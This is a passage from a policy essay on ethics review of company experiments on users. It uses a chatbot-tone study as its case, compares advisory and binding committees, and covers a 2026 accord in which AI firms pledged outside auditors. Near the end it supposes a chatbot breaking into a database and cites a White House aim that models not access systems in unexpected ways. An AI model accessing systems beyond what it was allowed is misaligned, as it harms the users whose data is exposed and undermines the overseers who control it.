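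The reviewers set three conditions. The company must get consent to a study of the chatbot's tone, but it need not reveal which version each person gets. It must exclude anyone who has mentioned self-harm. And a clinician from outside the company must review conversations that suggest a crisis and be able to stop the study.

| | Advisory and secret committee | Binding and public committee |
|---|---|---|
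| Result | The product manager accepts the exclusion, rejects the other two conditions and starts the study | The study can't start until the team meets all three conditions |
| Record | An internal memo listing the reviewers' concerns | The design, the risks, the conditions, the votes and the members' ties to the company |
| Who can read it | The reviewers, the manager and the company's lawyers | An outside auditor at any time, and everyone after the study |
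| Who can object beforehand | The reviewers, but only to the manager who wants the study | Any reviewer, by voting against it, and the research team, by appealing |
| Who can object afterwards | An employee willing to leak the memo | Participants, independent psychologists, journalists and regulators |

The two committees understood the study equally well, so the difference in protection comes entirely from their authority. The record can't be made public until the study ends, because users who read about it might behave differently. Publication therefore can't protect these 20,000 people, but it gives the company a reason to be more careful next time. A committee with binding authority that met in secret would protect them just as well, but if its members later became lenient, nobody outside would know.

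Neither committee would help if a research lead classed the experiment as a routine test of wording and didn't refer it for review. Only an audit of experiments that weren't referred would be likely to uncover that.

### Objections from companies

WHO reports that some companies avoid ethics committees because they fear disclosing their intellectual property. A public record can leave out most trade secrets, since it needs to describe what happened to people, not how the model works. In the chatbot study, though, the warmer tone may be the new product. The company could reasonably ask to delay publication until launch, but there should be a deadline, say a year after the study ends, because otherwise it could avoid publishing by never launching the product. The committee and the auditor should see everything from the start.

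Companies also want quick decisions, which WHO suggests is one reason they prefer internal or commercial review. Binding review need not always be slow. A finance employee told Hadley and colleagues that low-risk approvals could be almost instant and that complex ones took two weeks to a month. An interviewee said that in health, the full process could take more than a year for tools used with electronic health records. A month's wait is justified when it protects 20,000 lonely people, but it is too long for a test of a button's colour. A fast route like Facebook's would solve this if auditors regularly checked what went through it.

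A more serious objection is that companies will do less research if they have to publish the results. A company that fears bad publicity could give every user the warmer chatbot and never measure whether it does harm. Regulators could discourage this by requiring review whenever a change poses a serious risk to users, whether or not the company calls it research. The committee could then require the company to measure harm as a condition of making the change. Companies would resist extending the committee's work from research into product decisions, and some useful studies would probably still not be done. Publishing the committee's decisions but not every result would reduce that loss.

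Finally, a duty to disclose has little effect if nobody can enforce it. Clinical researchers have a well-established obligation to publish trial results, but many don't comply. According to WHO, 83.4% of trials in the European Union and 77.4% in the United States had published their results by October 2024. Company experiments on users have no comparable public register, so outsiders can't calculate what share goes unpublished.

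Until there is a law with penalties, a university could require a company to sign a contract making the decision of its ethics committee binding and public before university researchers help design the company's experiment. This would close the gap that let Facebook's experiment with Cornell researchers escape review, but only for companies that want a university's help.

### The auditors due by 31 December

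Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, promising to let outsiders check some of their work. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the accord's steps as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord leaves open whether the steps should later become law.

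In December the companies each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board of directors meet to review compliance. The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish their work.

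The accord also has no rules on who may be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. An auditor could therefore check controls it had helped design, or agree to leave the main risks out of its report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does lack these rules. Desai's proposals, which include disclosing business ties before an audit begins and stating in the report what the auditor did not examine, would suit audits of ethics committees too.

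The accord does little so far for people in company experiments. The controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An auditor might discover that a chatbot had broken into a database, and so protect the users whose data was stored there. But the chatbot in the loneliness study would be doing what the company intended, so it could pass such an audit while the company experimented on 20,000 people without their consent.

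The companies could change this without creating a new institution. If their minimum standards required ethics review of risky experiments on users, the auditors could check a sample of experiments and report violations to the independent directors.
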